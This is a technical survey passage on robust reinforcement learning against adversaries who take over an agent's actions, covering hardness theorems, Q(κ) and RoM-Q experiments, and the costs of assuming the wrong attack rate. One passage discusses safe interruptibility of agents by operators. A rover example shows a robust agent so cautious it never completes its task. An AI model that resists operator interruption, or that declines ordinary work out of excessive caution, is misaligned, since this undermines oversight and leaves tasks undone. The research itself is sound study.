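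The agent in this example may know the radius, the rewards and that the bad state exists, but it still does not know how to recover, because it has never been in the state it would have to recover from. It cannot learn this from a correct assumption about the size of the threat.

Lu and colleagues note that the result still holds if the bad state can be reached in training, but only with probability 2⁻ᴴ from the good state, which is about one in a billion for 30 steps. An earlier paper claimed that regret grows only with √K if every transition has some chance of occurring in training. Lu and colleagues report an essential flaw in its proof, as do He, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*.

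### Assumptions that make learning possible

A simulator that the agent can set to any state removes the difficulty. Ten trials of each action in the bad state would produce about nine returns to the good state with one action and two with the other, which would usually be enough to show which action is better. A simulator that always starts in the good state would not help, because it is equivalent to another training environment.

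Recorded data can replace the simulator if they cover the states that the worst environment reaches. The known guarantees for learning from recorded data include a coefficient for this coverage, and the agent needs more data when coverage is poorer. Somebody must therefore have already visited the failure states and recorded what happened there.

Lu and colleagues propose a different assumption, vanishing minimal value, which requires the worst state to be worth exactly zero under the best robust policy. Because rewards cannot be negative, some state is then worth zero at every step, whatever policy the agent follows.

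This helps because of how the worst environment uses its freedom. It takes a share ρ of the probability away from the most valuable next states and gives it to the least valuable state anywhere. Suppose an action leads to states worth 10 and 4 with equal probability. With ρ = 0.1 and a worst state worth zero, the action's next state is worth

0.4 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.1 × 0 = 6

in the worst environment. Training can supply every number here except the final zero, which the designer has assumed. In the two-model example, the assumption would make the bad state worth zero whichever action the agent chose there, so the agent would have nothing left to learn about it.

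The assumption holds if the environment has fail states, which give zero reward and which the agent can never leave. In Lu and colleagues' stock control example, the business enters such a state when the backlog of unfilled orders passes a threshold. The cliff world does not meet this condition, because an agent that falls returns to the start and can carry on.

He and colleagues explain the effect of fail states differently. When a total-variation set includes fail states, the worst environment never makes a transition to any other state more likely than it is in training. States that the agent rarely saw in training therefore stay rare, and its decisions in the fail states make no difference.

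Under the vanishing-minimal-value assumption, Lu and colleagues' algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best robust one, for small enough ε, after a number of episodes of the order of

min{H, 1/ρ} × H²SA/ε²

up to logarithmic factors, for S states and A actions. With ρ = 0 this is the known cost of an ordinary problem. With episodes of 100 steps and ρ = 0.1, it is a tenth of that. More robustness costs less here because the worst environment can send the agent from any state to the worst one with probability ρ at each step. A head start therefore lasts only about 1/ρ steps, and the values that the agent has to tell apart lie closer together. Without the assumption, a larger ρ increases the regret.

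The designer can also restrict the uncertainty set so that no transition's probability exceeds its training value by more than a fixed factor. A transition that never happens in training then never happens in the worst environment either. These factors multiply over an episode, so if each transition can become 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 times as likely, a particular sequence of 50 transitions can become about 190 times as likely. Lu and colleagues therefore require future rewards to be discounted at least as fast as this product grows, which here means a discount factor γ of at most 0.9. A reward 50 steps away then has at most about 1/190 of the weight of an immediate one. The restriction suits a system whose known problems become more frequent, but it doesn't cover new kinds of problems.

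### Measuring the difficulty

The two-model example is an extreme case. He and colleagues measure how close other problems come to it with the supremal visitation ratio, C_vr. For each policy, step and state, they divide the probability of being in that state in the worst environment by the same probability in training, and C_vr is the largest such ratio. It equals 1 when there is no uncertainty, is infinite in the two-model example, and is about 100 million in the version where training reaches the bad state once in a billion tries.

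For the total-variation set, their algorithm needs on the order of C_vr S³AH⁴/ε² episodes. They also prove that, on some problems, any algorithm's regret grows at least as fast as √(C_vr K). The two bounds scale in the same way with C_vr and K, so a better algorithm could reduce the dependence on the number of states or the episode length, but not on C_vr. In their hardest cases C_vr is 2²ᴬ. With ten actions that is about a million, and the regret is at least on the order of 1,000√K. In a small simulation with six states and ten actions, the learned policy fell further behind the best one as they raised C_vr.

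A designer often cannot calculate C_vr beforehand. It depends on how often the agent visits each state in the worst environment, which in turn depends on the values of states that the agent may rarely reach in training.

In *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025) conclude more optimistically that rarely visited states cause no difficulty when the distance between environments is measured by the χ² or the Kullback–Leibler divergence, both of which exclude transitions that never occur in training. For χ², they report that learning takes on the order of H⁵(1 + σ)SA/ε² samples with no additional assumptions, where σ is the radius.

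A chain of coin flips casts doubt on the χ² result. Suppose heads moves the agent one state along the chain, and tails moves it to a safe state where it earns a point per step for the rest of the episode. At the end of the chain, the agent must choose between an action that earns a point and one that earns nothing. A χ² radius of 1 is enough to turn a fair coin into one that always lands heads. With 20 flips, the worst environment always takes the agent to the end of the chain, but training gets there about once in a million episodes. Each extra flip doubles the number of episodes needed to see the final choice once, whereas the reported bound grows only as a power of the chain's length, so the bound cannot hold for such chains unless it has some further condition. He et al. also prove that exponentially hard cases exist for both χ² and Kullback–Leibler sets.

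Ghosh and colleagues prove a corresponding result for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Their bound is inversely proportional to the smallest positive transition probability under the best robust policy, so rare transitions make it large. It also contains the factor exp(2H²), where H is the number of steps in an episode. For ten steps, this factor exceeds 10⁸⁶. The result proves that learning eventually succeeds, but the bound is too large to help a designer plan how much training to do.

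*Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) shows that support shift also makes regret grow in proportion to K when several agents act together. Even without support shift, regret on some problems grows at least as fast as the square root of the product of K and the number of joint actions. Five agents with four actions each have 1,024 joint actions, which multiplies the square root of K by 32.

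The July 2026 revision of Lu and colleagues' paper still contains the hardness theorem and also covers games against an opponent who changes his policy between episodes. These games require a stronger zero-value assumption, which is that for every pair of policies the agent and the opponent might follow, some state is worth zero. Assuming this only for the best policies would not be enough, because the learner cannot choose the opponent's policy.

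### Why takeovers avoid the theorem

The adversary in a total-variation set can move the agent from any state to any other, even where no route exists, whereas the attacker in the κ-operator can choose only from the agent's own actions. Wang, Si and colleagues (2025) warn in *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* that an adversary that is too strong makes an agent prepare for unrealistic disasters, while one that is too weak leaves out changes the agent may meet.

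Every takeover at rate κ leaves the agent's action in place with probability 1 − κ, so it shifts the probabilities of the next states by at most κ and lies inside a total-variation set of radius κ. But that set also includes jumps that none of the agent's actions could produce, and the hardness proof depends on one of them.

In the two-model example, both actions in the good state keep the agent there, so an attacker who chooses the agent's actions can't move it to the bad state, whatever κ is. The agent earns 3 points in both models, and its ignorance about the bad state doesn't reduce its score.

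If we add a third action that takes the agent from the good state to the bad one, both the attacker and the agent can use it. If the agent explores on one step in ten and picks among the three actions at random, it takes the new action on one step in thirty. In 3,000 episodes, it will enter the bad state at the second step about 100 times and can compare the actions there. In larger worlds too, an attacker limited to the agent's actions can only produce sequences of moves that the agent could have produced itself, so an agent that keeps trying every action has some chance of visiting every state the attacker could take it to.

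A chance of visiting the failure states does not guarantee that an agent can learn from them in a reasonable amount of training, but Liu and colleagues' result for ARRLC closes much of this gap. Because ARRLC acts out attacks at the assumed rate during training, the number of episodes it needs grows only polynomially with H, S and A. It always begins from the normal starting state and needs neither previously recorded data nor a state known to be worth zero.

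### Observing harm without observing attacks

These results suggest a limit on what an agent can learn from assumptions alone, though none of the papers proves it. The κ-operator lets an agent learn without observing attacks, but the agent can calculate what an attacker would do only after learning how much harm its own bad actions cause, either from its own mistakes or in a simulator.

Suppose the designer of the cliff world puts up a fence during training, so that a step towards the edge loses the agent one point and leaves it where it is. The agent learns that this step is almost harmless. For any κ below 1, it has no reason to move away from the edge, because the worst action in its table scores only slightly lower than the best. If the designer then removes the fence, the agent will walk beside a drop whose penalty it never learned. The fence was a safety measure, but it created the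 kind of gap that the theorem describes.

Without the fence, the agent has accidents while it learns. If it picks one of its four actions at random on one step in ten, it steps over the edge about once in every forty moves alongside it. Over 1,000 crossings of ten squares each, it falls about 250 times. Falls in a simulator do no real damage, but the agent then learns the simulator's estimate of the damage.

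A designer who knows how bad a failure is can also set the agent's value for it directly, much as Lu and colleagues assume a worst value of zero. This works best for failures that end the episode. If the agent can recover, a single number for the failure does not show which action to take next, which is the knowledge missing in the two-model example.

The κ-operator's advantage also depends on the agent having every action the attacker has. An intruder in a power network may open a circuit breaker that the agent does not control. The agent's Q-function has no entry for that action, and the agent may never reach the resulting state through exploration. The designer could add the breaker to the agent's actions in a simulator, but only after recognizing that an attacker might target it.

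Broken hardware can cause the same problem. A motor stuck at full power behaves like a controller that repeats one of the agent's actions. A motor that delivers half its normal power changes the effect of every command, including the commands the agent would use to recover. The values the agent learned on the undamaged machine no longer apply, and practising bad actions on that machine would not have corrected them.

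Some states are reachable only through many bad actions in a row. An agent that has four actions and picks one at random on one step in ten will make ten particular wrong moves in a row less than once in 10¹⁶ attempts. A learner that seeks out actions it has rarely tried may get there far sooner. ARRLC is such a learner, but it explores according to the attack in its prior. If takeovers are independent and each step has a probability κ = 0.1 of one, the chance of ten in a row is one in ten billion. The states they lead to then have almost no effect on the guaranteed value, so the certificate can be tight even when the agent has learned very little about them. An intruder who keeps control for ten steps would take the agent there on his first attempt.

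## Grid-world and network experiments trained without attacks

Between 2018 and 2021, Klima, Bloembergen and their co-authors tested how robust imagined attacks can make an agent. In most tests, they trained agents in tiny simulated worlds without attacking them, then attacked the trained policies. Support shift hardly arises in such worlds because the agents can reach every kind of failure through their own mistakes.

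### Two agents steering one robot

In the first of their 2018 papers, Klima and colleagues had two agents steer a robot across a ten-by-ten grid with puddles. One agent chose whether to move the robot right and the other chose whether to move it down, so together they could also move it diagonally. The agents lost 1 point for each move and 1,000 points for stepping into a puddle, which also ended the episode. Klima and colleagues trained each method for 50,000 episodes without attacks, then tested it for 50,000 episodes in which an attacker sometimes took control of one of the two agents. They averaged the results over 100 runs.

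For the October 2018 paper, Klima and colleagues kept the rewards but used a six-by-six grid in which the robot could also move up, left, or two squares to the right. Training lasted 200,000 episodes, again without attacks, and testing another 50,000 with them. In both grids, Q(κ) learned longer paths once κ was high enough:

| κ | Path length, ten-by-ten grid | Path length, six-by-six grid |
|---|---|---|
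| 0 | 10 | 6 |
| 0.001 | not shown | 6 |
| 0.01 | 13 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 15 | 8 |
| 0.3 | 16 | not shown |

These lengths probably include the starting square, since nine diagonal moves are enough to cross the larger grid.

The penalties explain most of the pattern. A square is exposed if an attacker who seizes one particular agent there can put the robot in a puddle. Each agent is the victim with probability κ/2, so at κ = 0.01 the robot loses about 0.005 × 1,000 = 5 points on average at an exposed square, and avoiding even one is worth three extra moves. At κ = 0.001 the average loss is half a point, which is less than the penalty for a single move. In the larger grid, Q(κ) accordingly stepped into puddles more often than some of the other methods when the attack rate was 0.001, but still earned more reward.

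In the larger grid, the robot could not move left or up, even under attack, so Q(κ) learned to keep its distance on the left side of a puddle but pass close by on the right. Keeping away from puddles on both sides would have wasted moves. In the smaller grid, the path at κ = 0.01 was the same length as the one Q-learning found but ran further from the puddles.

With κ set to the true attack rate, Q(κ) earned the most reward in the larger grid at every range of rates tested, from 0.001 to 0.9. Expected SARSA(κ) also beat the three baselines, Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA. In the smaller grid, Q(κ) clearly beat Q-learning, and Expected SARSA(κ) did at least as well as Expected SARSA.

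The October paper also includes a harder version in which the two agents cannot communicate. Each learns its own Q-function, assumes that its partner will repeat the action it has taken most often, and allows only for attacks on itself. Q(κ) still beat Q-learning. SARSA often failed to reach the goal, and even its best runs, about a quarter of the total, did far worse than the κ methods. Klima and colleagues attribute this to SARSA's constant exploration combined with the huge penalty, which made its estimates vary too much to converge. Beating SARSA is therefore weak evidence in these experiments. Expected SARSA is a better comparison, because it learns caution from its own exploration without the instability.

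### The cliff and the puddles at known attack rates

In the 2019 paper, Klima and colleagues added the single-agent cliff and reduced the penalty for a puddle to 100 points, the same as for a fall. They trained each method for 100,000 episodes without attacks, tested it on 50,000 episodes with attack rates from 0.001 to 0.2, and averaged the results over ten runs. The κ methods again received the true attack rate.

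In the puddle world, Q(κ) did best over the whole range of attack rates. The κ methods also did well on the cliff, but at some attack rates Expected SARSA or SARSA did about as well. Klima and colleagues attribute this to the cliff having few paths that are both safe and high in reward.

The standard grid has three rows above the cliff, so the sensible paths take 13, 15 or 17 moves. By a rough calculation, the row along the edge is best for attack rates below about 0.002, the middle row for rates up to about 0.04, and the top row for higher rates. An Expected SARSA learner that explores on one step in ten falls often enough to learn to avoid the edge without any prior. It must still choose between the other two rows, and at attack rates of a few per cent the wrong choice lowers its score by about two points per episode. Every route also begins beside the cliff, so an attacker who controls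 the first move can push the agent into the cliff, whatever the agent has learned. This adds the same unavoidable loss to every method's score.

The puddle world offers more routes, including several of equal length that pass at different distances from the puddles. Q-learning values these equally. Q(κ) takes the less exposed one even at κ = 0.001, and any positive κ would break the tie in the same way. Part of its advantage at low attack rates may therefore come from assuming an attacker at all, whatever the assumed rate.

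Exploration also substitutes less well for the prior in this world, because the two agents have twelve joint actions, compared with four actions in the cliff world. If exploration picks evenly among the twelve, a particular wrong joint action comes up on average once in 120 steps, compared with once in 40 for a wrong action in the cliff world.

### Learners that experience the attacks

One experiment in the 2019 paper did include attacks during training. Klima and colleagues trained all five methods under three conditions: with every chosen action carried out, with a random action on 10% of steps, and with an attack on 10% of steps. In the last condition, both the ordinary learners and the κ methods faced simulated attacks from the first episode, but the κ methods also had a correct prior of κ = 0.1. The comparison therefore comes close to measuring what the prior adds for an agent that already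 has experience of attacks.

Klima and colleagues tested each method at a range of learning rates. They measured early performance as the average return over the first 100 episodes, in 300 runs, and converged performance as the average return over 100,000 episodes, in ten runs. The κ methods had the best early performance under all three conditions, with the clearest lead under attack. In converged performance, they beat Q-learning and SARSA and did at least as well as Expected SARSA.

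Q(κ) leads early because a fall off the cliff lowers its estimate of both the step it took and the square it stepped from. In ordinary Q-learning, the fall lowers only the estimate for the step, because the square's value depends only on the best action there. If ten falls have lowered the estimate for the fatal step from −13 to −78, then at κ = 0.1 the square's value drops by 6.5 points, which is enough to justify a detour.

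A hundred crossings of the cliff take at least 1,300 moves, so the ordinary learners experienced well over a hundred takeovers in the early phase alone. A shortage of attacks therefore does not explain the advantage. If attacks had come once in 10,000 steps, most of these learners would have experienced none in that phase.

Early performance here means reward collected during training, including the effect of falls caused by exploration. Q(κ) did less well in the first 2018 paper, in which Klima and colleagues stopped training after 1,000 to 10,000 episodes and then attacked the policies. Q(κ) and Q-learning needed more training to reach their final level than the three SARSA-family methods, although the κ methods did best in the end. An agent can therefore collect more reward than others while it learns and still take longer to settle on its final policy.

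The converged results are harder to interpret because the 2019 paper does not specify which action's value the learner updates when an attacker replaces the agent's action. It could be the intended action or the executed one. For example, an agent beside the cliff might choose to move right, be pushed down instead and lose 100 points. If it updates the executed action, it lowers the value of moving down, which was already low, and moving right keeps its good value. If it updates the intended action, it lowers the value of moving right, and after enough attacks it treats the whole edge as dangerous.

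This matters greatly for Q-learning. A Q-learner that records executed actions treats attacks as extra exploration, which its target ignores, so it goes back to the edge however often attackers push it off. Research on switching agents off has treated the same indifference as desirable. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents small test environments for safety problems, describes the desired agent as one that neither seeks nor avoids interruption by its operators. Following Orseau and Armstrong, it classes Q-learning as suitable when the interruption overrides the agent's action, and SARSA as unsuitable unless modified. According to *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an agent that is safely interruptible in this sense learns the policy that would be best if it were never interrupted again. This is useful when an operator interrupts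 the agent, but it leaves the agent unprepared for an intruder.

The choice of record affects the other learners too:

| Learner | If it records executed actions | If it records intended actions |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | ignores the attacks | plans for the 10% attack rate |
| Expected SARSA | allows only for its own exploration | allows for exploration and attacks |
| SARSA | allows for exploration and attacks | allows for exploration and attacks |
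| Q(κ) with κ = 0.1 | plans for the 10% attack rate | plans for a rate of 19% |

The 19% comes from counting the attacks twice. The learner's recorded experience would already include them, and its target would add them again, as if the agent kept control on only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of steps.

If the learners recorded executed actions, neither Q-learning nor Expected SARSA could learn from the attacks. In that case, Expected SARSA kept up with the κ methods only because its exploration happened to make it cautious enough, and the experiment provides almost no evidence about learning from attacks. If they recorded intended actions, the result is more interesting, because an agent with no prior eventually matched agents given the correct prior.

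The 2019 paper's results weakly suggest that its Q-learner recorded executed actions rather than intended ones. At an attack rate of 10%, a Q-learner that recorded intended actions should move to the top row of the cliff grid, where its exploration does little harm, and nearly catch up with the κ methods. The paper's Q-learner finished behind them. But the experiment used constant learning rates, some of them very high, which could hold back either kind of Q-learner by making its estimates noisy. The early lead of the κ methods doesn't depend on which actions the Q-learner recorded, though it was measured with a prior that was exactly right.

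### Repetitions and extensions

Klima's October 2019 thesis, *Multi-Agent Learning for Security and Sustainability*, includes the cliff and puddle experiments from that year's paper but adds no larger ones. It leaves agents that cannot communicate to future work, although the October 2018 paper had already tried a simple version of this setting. Klima acknowledges that the formal model makes an attack equally likely in every state and at every time step, and he suggests extending it to attacks that last several steps.

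In 2023, Liu and colleagues used the cliff grid world again to compare Q(κ) with their own learner, which trained on simulated attacks. Nobody appears to have repeated the puddle experiments independently or run them in a much larger world. In the closest follow-up, two of the original four researchers and a new colleague replaced the grid with a small network and let the attacker choose its victim.

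### An attacker who picks the most damaging node

In the puddle worlds, each agent was equally likely to be seized, but an intruder in a power grid or a computer network would look for the component whose loss does the most harm. *Robust Multi-agent Q-learning in Cooperative Games with Adversaries* (Nisioti, Bloembergen and Kaisers, 2021) introduces RoM-Q, a learning rule designed to defend against this kind of attacker.

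RoM-Q keeps one Q-function for the joint actions of N nodes and assumes that an attacker can seize K of them. After each training step, it works out the value of the state it has reached in three stages:

1. It lists every possible set of K seized nodes.
2. For each set, it computes the best policy for the remaining nodes against the worst actions of the seized ones.
3. It takes the set with the lowest resulting value and uses that value in the usual update.

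If seizing node 1 would leave the system worth −20 and seizing node 2 would leave it worth −60, the rule of Klima and colleagues averages the two attacks to −40, while RoM-Q uses −60. RoM-Q also needs no attack rate, because its target assumes an attack at every step. A single agent could do nothing under constant attack, but the healthy nodes in a network can still act. The designer has to specify how many nodes are seized, but not how often attacks occur.

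As in Klima's work, the order of moves matters, and the paper is inconsistent about it. In its formula for the value, the healthy nodes respond to the attacker's action, but in its pseudocode they commit first to a random mixture of actions, as in minimax-Q, which gives an equal or lower value.

Nisioti and colleagues tested RoM-Q on two linked nodes that process tasks. Each node holds up to three tasks, and at each step a new one arrives at each node with probability one half. A node can execute a task, pass one to its neighbour, do both or do neither. Node 1 loses 4 points for executing a task and node 2 loses 1, while either node loses 2 for passing a task on. Each node earns 8 points for every step on which it does not overflow. An overflow carries a 100-point penalty and ends the episode, which otherwise lasts 50 steps.

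In this network, the strategy that earns the most points is also vulnerable to attack. Node 1 saves a point by passing a task to node 2, because passing takes two points and execution at node 2 takes one, while execution at node 1 takes four. Each node receives an average of half a task per step, so handling the tasks takes an average of 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2 points. That leaves 14 of the 16 points available per step, or 700 per episode, which matches the optimum given by Nisioti and colleagues. But this strategy relies on node 1 not sending node 2 too many tasks, so an attacker who controls node 1 can flood node 2.

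They trained RoM-Q, Q-learning and minimax-Q for a million steps each without attacks, in 40 independent runs. All three learned to avoid overflows in normal operation after about 200,000 steps, but their policies differed. Q-learning let both nodes stay close to capacity, since doing nothing carries no penalty. Minimax-Q kept them at low or medium loads. RoM-Q executed tasks often, even when a node held only one, whereas minimax-Q stayed idle in that case.

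In the tests, an attacker seized one node with a set probability at each step. The Q-learning policy's reward collapsed once that probability exceeded 0.1. RoM-Q earned the highest reward against every attacker tested, and it kept the network mostly clear of overflow even when the attacker seized one node at every step.

Without attacks, RoM-Q and minimax-Q earned slightly less than Q-learning. Playing safe loses few points in this network. If node 1 executed all its own tasks, it would lose half a point per step, or 25 points out of 700. In a system where playing safe loses more points, an agent that plans for an attack at every step would do worse, particularly if attacks were rare.

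### What the test attackers knew

All these experiments test the agents against attackers built from learned Q-functions, as the methods assume. In the grid worlds of Klima and colleagues, the attacker takes the action with the lowest value in the agent's own Q-function, so each method faced a different opponent. Such an attacker may also miss a fatal action if the agent has never learned that it is fatal. This can hardly matter after 100,000 episodes in a grid of 36 or 48 squares, but it would in a system too large to explore fully.

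Nisioti and colleagues improved on this by building an attacker from each of the three methods' Q-functions and testing every policy against all three attackers. RoM-Q's lead therefore does not come only from facing an attacker built from its own Q-function.

The attackers that Nisioti and colleagues tested are still weaker than they could be. They choose each action on the assumption that the healthy node will give the best possible reply, although that node follows a fixed policy they could exploit. They also judge actions by Q-values, which under Q-learning are calculated as if no further attacks will follow, so they may overlook a move that does little harm now but sets up an overflow two steps later. The researchers observed attackers executing tasks only to raise the cost, which empties the node they are trying to overflow. They describe their attack as short-sighted, but argue that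 this suits intruders who want to do the most damage in a short time. They did not test attackers who plan several steps ahead or learn how the agent behaves.

### Why RoM-Q does not scale

With two nodes and one attacker, RoM-Q has only two sets of victims to consider. In general there are

N! / (K! (N − K)!)

sets, the number of ways to choose K nodes out of N. (The formula printed in the paper contains the factorial of a negative number, apparently by mistake.) Three attackers among 20 nodes make 1,140 sets, and five among 100 make about 75 million. RoM-Q solves a separate optimisation problem, a linear program, for each set at every training step. A million steps with 20 nodes and three attackers would therefore require more than a billion linear programs.

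The Q-function, stored as a table, becomes unmanageable even sooner. Each node has four possible loads and four actions, so every added node multiplies the table's size by 16, from 256 entries for two nodes to about a trillion for ten. By comparison, ten nodes with three attackers have only 120 possible sets of victims. Larger systems would need a neural network in place of the table.

Nisioti and colleagues suggest examining a random sample of the sets, or converting the problem to a standard form with known approximate solutions. Sampling is a poor fit for this attacker, who always chooses the most damaging set. If only one of the 1,140 sets is catastrophic, a random sample of 100 will miss it more than 90% of the time.

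## Choosing the assumed attacker and attack rate, and the cost of choosing wrongly

In most of the grid-world tests, Klima and colleagues gave the κ methods the true attack rate and then attacked in the way the methods assumed. The designer of a real system has to choose both the rate and the kind of attack before seeing either. A prior over controllers involves at least six choices. The puddle-world tests of Q(κ) used these values:

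| Choice | Value in the puddle-world tests |
|---|---|
| Who can take control | one attacker |
| What he aims at | the lowest total reward for the agent |
| Which component he seizes | either agent, with equal probability |
| In which states | every state, at the same rate |
| For how long | one step, whatever happened on the step before |
| How often | with probability κ at each step |

Nisioti and colleagues remark that "safety is in the eye of the designer", because different methods anticipate different types of attack.

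### Who takes control, and why

In the earlier example, the best and worst actions are worth −10 and −100 in the risky state, and −12 and −14 in the safe one. Against an attacker, the safe state is better once κ exceeds about 0.023. If the designer expects only a fault that picks actions at random, the fault picks the worse of the two actions half the time, so the agent chooses the risky state up to a rate of 2/44, about 0.045. If each state had ten actions and only one were bad, the threshold would be about 0.23. An agent prepared for random faults on one step in ten would then choose the risky state. An attacker acting at that rate would reduce its result to −19, compared with −12.2 in the safe state.

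The opposite mistake, preparing for the worst attacker when only random faults occur, does less harm because the agent keeps its guaranteed minimum. Preparing for an attacker with one specific goal gives no such guarantee if the real attacker has a different goal. For example, if the designer of a delivery robot expects a thief to steer it to a side door, the robot may learn to avoid the door by passing close to a staircase, where a vandal can push it down the stairs.

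### Which component, and in which states

Suppose an attacker seizes one of 20 nodes on 10% of steps. If the attacker picks the node at random, each node faces an attack rate of 0.005, low enough for the agent to prefer the risky state in the example above. If the attacker always picks the most important node, that node faces a rate of 0.1, which an agent that assumed random choice would underestimate. RoM-Q avoids this error by assuming the attacker picks the node whose seizure does the most damage.

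Components can also fail together. Klima and colleagues include the case in which the attacker controls both agents at once in their 2018 formula, but give it a probability of zero. If two agents each failed independently on 5% of steps, they would fail together on one step in 400. But two agents that share a network connection may both fail whenever the connection does, and then neither can correct the other.

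An attack rate averaged over states can also hide attacks concentrated in a few of them. Suppose a robot makes 100 moves per trip, ten of them beside a drop, and an intruder seizes one move per trip. The average rate is 0.01, but if the intruder always seizes a move beside the drop, the rate there is 0.1. *Robust Reinforcement Learning under model misspecification* (2021) describes a simulated attacker that also times its attacks, though it changes the environment instead of seizing the agent's actions. It attacks when the agent is certain what to do, which for some agents means that the gap between the highest and lowest action values is large. The paper cites earlier research as finding that well-timed attacks are much more efficient than regular ones.

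That gap is the spread from the two-state example, which was 90 in the risky state and 2 in the safe one. An intruder who uses it to time his attacks will concentrate on the states where underestimating the attack rate does the most harm.

The general formula of Klima and colleagues allows a different rate in every state, so a designer could let the assumed rate rise with the spread, which the agent already estimates. The designer would then need to check the convergence proof, which relies on the update being a non-expansion. If the rate rises too steeply, raising the value of the best action can lower the value of the state, and the update loses this property.

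### How long a takeover lasts

In the cliff grid, an attacker needs three pushes in a row to force an agent from the top row over the edge. If takeovers are independent and κ = 0.1, the probability that the attacker controls three given steps in a row is 0.1³, or one in a thousand, so the top row seems fairly safe under that assumption. If the attacker still controls 10% of all steps but keeps control from each step to the next with probability 0.9, the probability rises to 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081, or about one in twelve.

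Longer takeovers can also change which path is best. If the intruder keeps control until the agent falls, distance from the edge offers no protection, because he can walk the agent down from any row. Only the number of moves on which he might break in matters. If he breaks in on 1% of moves, he does so on about 12% of trips along the 13-move edge path and about 16% of trips along the 17-move top row. The shortest path is therefore best, and an ordinary Q-learner finds it. Q(κ) with κ = 0.1 would take the longest of the three sensible paths and fall more often.

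A designer who expects lasting takeovers can use two rates, a probability λ that an intruder gains control on a given step and a probability μ that he loses it. The agent then learns one Q-function for the steps it controls and another for those the intruder controls:

Q₁(s, a) = r + γ [ (1 − λ) max Q₁(s′, a′) + λ min Q₂(s′, a′) ]

Q₂(s, a) = r + γ [ μ max Q₁(s′, a′) + (1 − μ) min Q₂(s′, a′) ]

If μ = 1 − λ, the two functions are identical and the method is Q(κ) with κ = λ. A small μ represents an intruder who is hard to remove. In their first paper, Klima and colleagues suggest treating takeovers as "malicious" options, where an option is a policy that, once started, runs until a stopping condition holds. They did not test the idea, and it gives the designer two probabilities to estimate instead of one.

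### Tests with a wrong attack rate

Klima and colleagues tested the effect of assuming the wrong attack rate in three papers. In both 2018 papers, they trained the κ methods with fixed rates of 0.01 and 0.1, then attacked the policies at rates from 0.001 to 0.2. In both the ten-by-ten and the six-by-six puddle grid, Q(κ) beat the three baselines at true rates up to 0.05 when trained with a rate of 0.01, and at true rates from 0.1 upward when trained with a rate of 0.1.

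So Q(κ) could underestimate the rate by a factor of five and still come first. It tolerated overestimates less well. The agent that assumed a rate of 0.1 no longer came first when the actual rate was 0.05, the next lower rate tested. Path length may explain the difference. In the smaller grid, the path for κ = 0.01 is safer without adding any moves, so the agent loses nothing when attacks are rare, whereas the path for κ = 0.1 adds two moves to every trip.

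The advantage was smaller when the two agents could not communicate. At an assumed attack rate of 0.01, both κ methods clearly beat Q-learning and SARSA but only matched Expected SARSA, which does not use an assumed attack rate. At 0.1, Expected SARSA(κ) beat all the baselines.

In the 2019 paper, Klima and colleagues fixed κ at 0.1 and tested a range of true rates around it. The κ methods beat every baseline in the puddle world and performed about as well as SARSA on the cliff, though SARSA's results varied widely between runs. They conclude that the methods are robust to small errors in the model.

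The cliff is a weak test of this claim. By the earlier rough calculation, the top row is the best path at every rate above about 0.04, so an agent that assumes 0.1 takes the right path whether the true rate is 0.05 or 0.2. In general, assuming the wrong rate changes the agent's behaviour only if the best policy changes at some threshold between the assumed rate and the true one. A grid with three sensible paths has two such thresholds, while a large system with thousands of possible policies may have so many that even a small error matters.

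All three tests also compare a wrong prior with no prior, so they show that a rough guess is often better than ignoring attacks, but they do not directly measure how much reward an agent loses by guessing wrongly. They cover only wrong attack rates, not wrong assumptions about the attacker's aim, the choice of victim or the length of a takeover.

### The cost of each mistake

The two-state example gives a direct measure of the loss:

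| Assumed rate | State chosen | Result if the true rate is 0.001 | Result if the true rate is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | risky | −10.09 | −19.00 |
| 0.1 | safe | −12.00 | −12.20 |

Assuming an attack rate of 0.01 when the true rate κ is 0.1 loses 6.8 points, while assuming 0.1 when κ is 0.001 loses 1.9. Overestimating the rate can never lose more than 2 points, the difference between the best actions in the two states, but the loss from underestimating it grows by 0.88 points for every 0.01 increase in κ.

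A designer who can't decide between the two rates can weight them by their probabilities. The safe state is then the better choice if the higher rate has more than a 22% chance of being correct, because the average rate exceeds 0.023. If the designer instead prepares for the worst case, the agent chooses the safe state however unlikely the higher rate is. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) similarly notes that averaging over all the environment models that fit the data is never more pessimistic than planning for the worst of them.

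The average rate is enough here because a single takeover does all the damage. If the damage required two takeovers in a row, the average would understate the risk, because uncertainty about the rate makes runs of attacks more likely. For example, if the rate is 0.1 with probability 0.22 and 0.001 otherwise, the chance of two consecutive takeovers is about 0.0022, but squaring the average rate gives only about 0.0005.

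Caution sacrifices little reward in this example because the safe state is nearly as good as the risky one. If the safe state's actions were instead worth −60 and −62, because playing safe meant leaving most of the work undone, the threshold would rise to 0.57. Assuming a rate of 0.6 when the true rate was 0.01 would then lose 49 points, and the reverse mistake would lose less than 3.

*A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Derman, Mann and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which an agent was too cautious to complete its task. A simulated Mars rover had 200 steps to cross a ten-by-ten grid, and every move towards the goal had a probability p of ending the episode with a penalty. In training p was 0.005, but the robust agent prepared for the worst of 15 values drawn at random between 0 and 1. The largest of 15 such values is 0.94 on average, so the agent planned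 for almost every move towards the goal to fail. In tests it avoided those moves, so it never failed but never reached the goal either. This happened even with p at 0.005, when a trip of 18 moves succeeds about nine times in ten.

If p had been 0.2, an 18-move trip would have succeeded less than once in 50 attempts, and staying put might have been sensible. The rover was useless because it prepared for far more failures than it faced, and because its only safe option was to do nothing.

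Derman and colleagues give a second reason why robust methods can be too cautious. To keep the calculation manageable, most such methods choose the worst case separately for every state and action, even when those worst cases could not occur together. For example, if a storm could block either of two valleys but never both, a rover planning this way would treat both as blocked.

### Where a rate could come from

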